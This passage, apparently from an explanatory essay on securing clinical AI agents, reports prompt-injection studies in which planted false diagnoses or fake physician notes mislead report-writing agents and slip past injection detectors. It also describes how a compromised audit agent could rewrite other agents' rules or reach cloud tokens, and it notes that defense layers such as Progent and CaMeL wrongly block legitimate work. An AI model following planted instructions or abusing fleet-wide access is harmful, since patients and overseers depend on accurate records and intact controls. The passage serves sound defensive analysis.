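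The tests also leave out the attacks that worry clinicians most. Shi and colleagues excluded two travel attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the information can change it, and that even a person couldn't tell the difference. A false note saying a specialist approved the lisinopril works the same way. Progent also doesn't protect text, so it wouldn't stop an agent from writing a misleading discharge summary.

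Kearns tested a medical report program before and after a redesign. When attackers placed a false diagnosis in the library of similar cases, the redesign cut their success rate from 48% to 20%, but when they wrote it in the patient's own record, the rate fell only from 76.7% to 73.3%. Kearns suggests the results may have differed because the report-writing agent read the patient's record directly but received the library entries only through another agent's structured output. Almost all the attacks that still succeeded after the redesign changed the diagnosis.

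Kearns's redesign raised the accuracy of the reports from 72.5% to 86.5% and added 7 to 22 seconds to a routine report. Security and usefulness therefore don't always conflict. Kearns also suggests having ordinary software copy test values into the report after the model finishes writing, so that planted text can't change them. The study didn't test this idea.

These limits, too, can wrongly refuse requests, which can hide an allergy or a drug from a clinical agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which Progent and CaMeL assigned unsuitable policies and blocked legitimate work in realistic tasks. Surapani and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure least privilege, and want tests to measure wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delay, as well as attacks stopped. A hospital could collect these figures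 itself by running the gate alongside the refill agent for a month, with doctors still approving every order.

### When layers fail together

Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a clinic has three layers that each miss one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But if 2% of attacks take control of something all the layers depend on, such as an administrator's login, those attacks get through no matter how many layers there are.

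| Layers | Attacks that defeat every layer at once | Attacks that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 10 |
| Three | 2% | 210 |
| Four | 2% | 201 |
| Three | 0.2% | 30 |

The fourth layer stops only nine more attacks, while making the common failure ten times rarer stops 180.

The audit agent in Maiti's fleet can log in to all nine machines, which is a common failure of this kind. An attacker who controls the agent doesn't have to escape a sandbox, because the planned allowlist lets it connect to every machine in the fleet. The agent also checks that the other agents have the current rules for handling untrusted text, and the same access could let an attacker change those rules. The credential proxy may not help either, because the allowlist includes Google's metadata service, which can issue access tokens for the machine's own cloud account.

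The audit agent also reads files from the machines where the other agents work. If planted text misled one of those agents, that agent could leave an instruction in its own workspace that misleads the auditor, which is a language model too. Maiti reports no such attack, but it remains possible because Maiti's limits on the auditor's cloud account and logs don't remove its access to the other machines.

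Maiti suggests replacing the agent with ordinary scanners, or separating the program that finds faults from the one that repairs them. Ordinary scanners seem the better choice, since searching for keys and checking file permissions don't require a language model. A small program on each machine could report its findings to a central server without giving that server a login to the machine. The company would lose some flexibility, but a fixed script can find faults like the four rated high-severity.

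The same text can defeat both a model and the model guarding it. Ji and colleagues describe attacks in which the planted text compromises the defending model along with the agent. Progent's solver avoids this because it reads only formal rules, but automatically approving every expansion gives up much of that independence. In Kearns's test, false instructions written as a physician's notes passed the injection detector and misled all five models because they resembled normal clinical writing.

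Kearns also couldn't tell which layers had stopped most of the attacks. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded against the original program. The list of permitted tools stopped six and the detector at most six. The other 31 could have failed because of any of the remaining changes, or because the models happened to answer differently. Before adding a layer, a hospital can run the same attacks on a copy of the system with invented patients, switching off each existing layer in turn. If switching one off changes nothing, either another layer stops the same attacks or the one switched off wasn't working.

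Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same clinical data. For the lisinopril renewal, the clinic might have the agent, the gate and the signing doctor check the potassium result in turn, but all three may read the same field in the EHR. If somebody has entered another patient's normal result there, all three will approve the drug. Comparing the value with the laboratory's own system would catch the error and add more protection than a fourth check of the same field.
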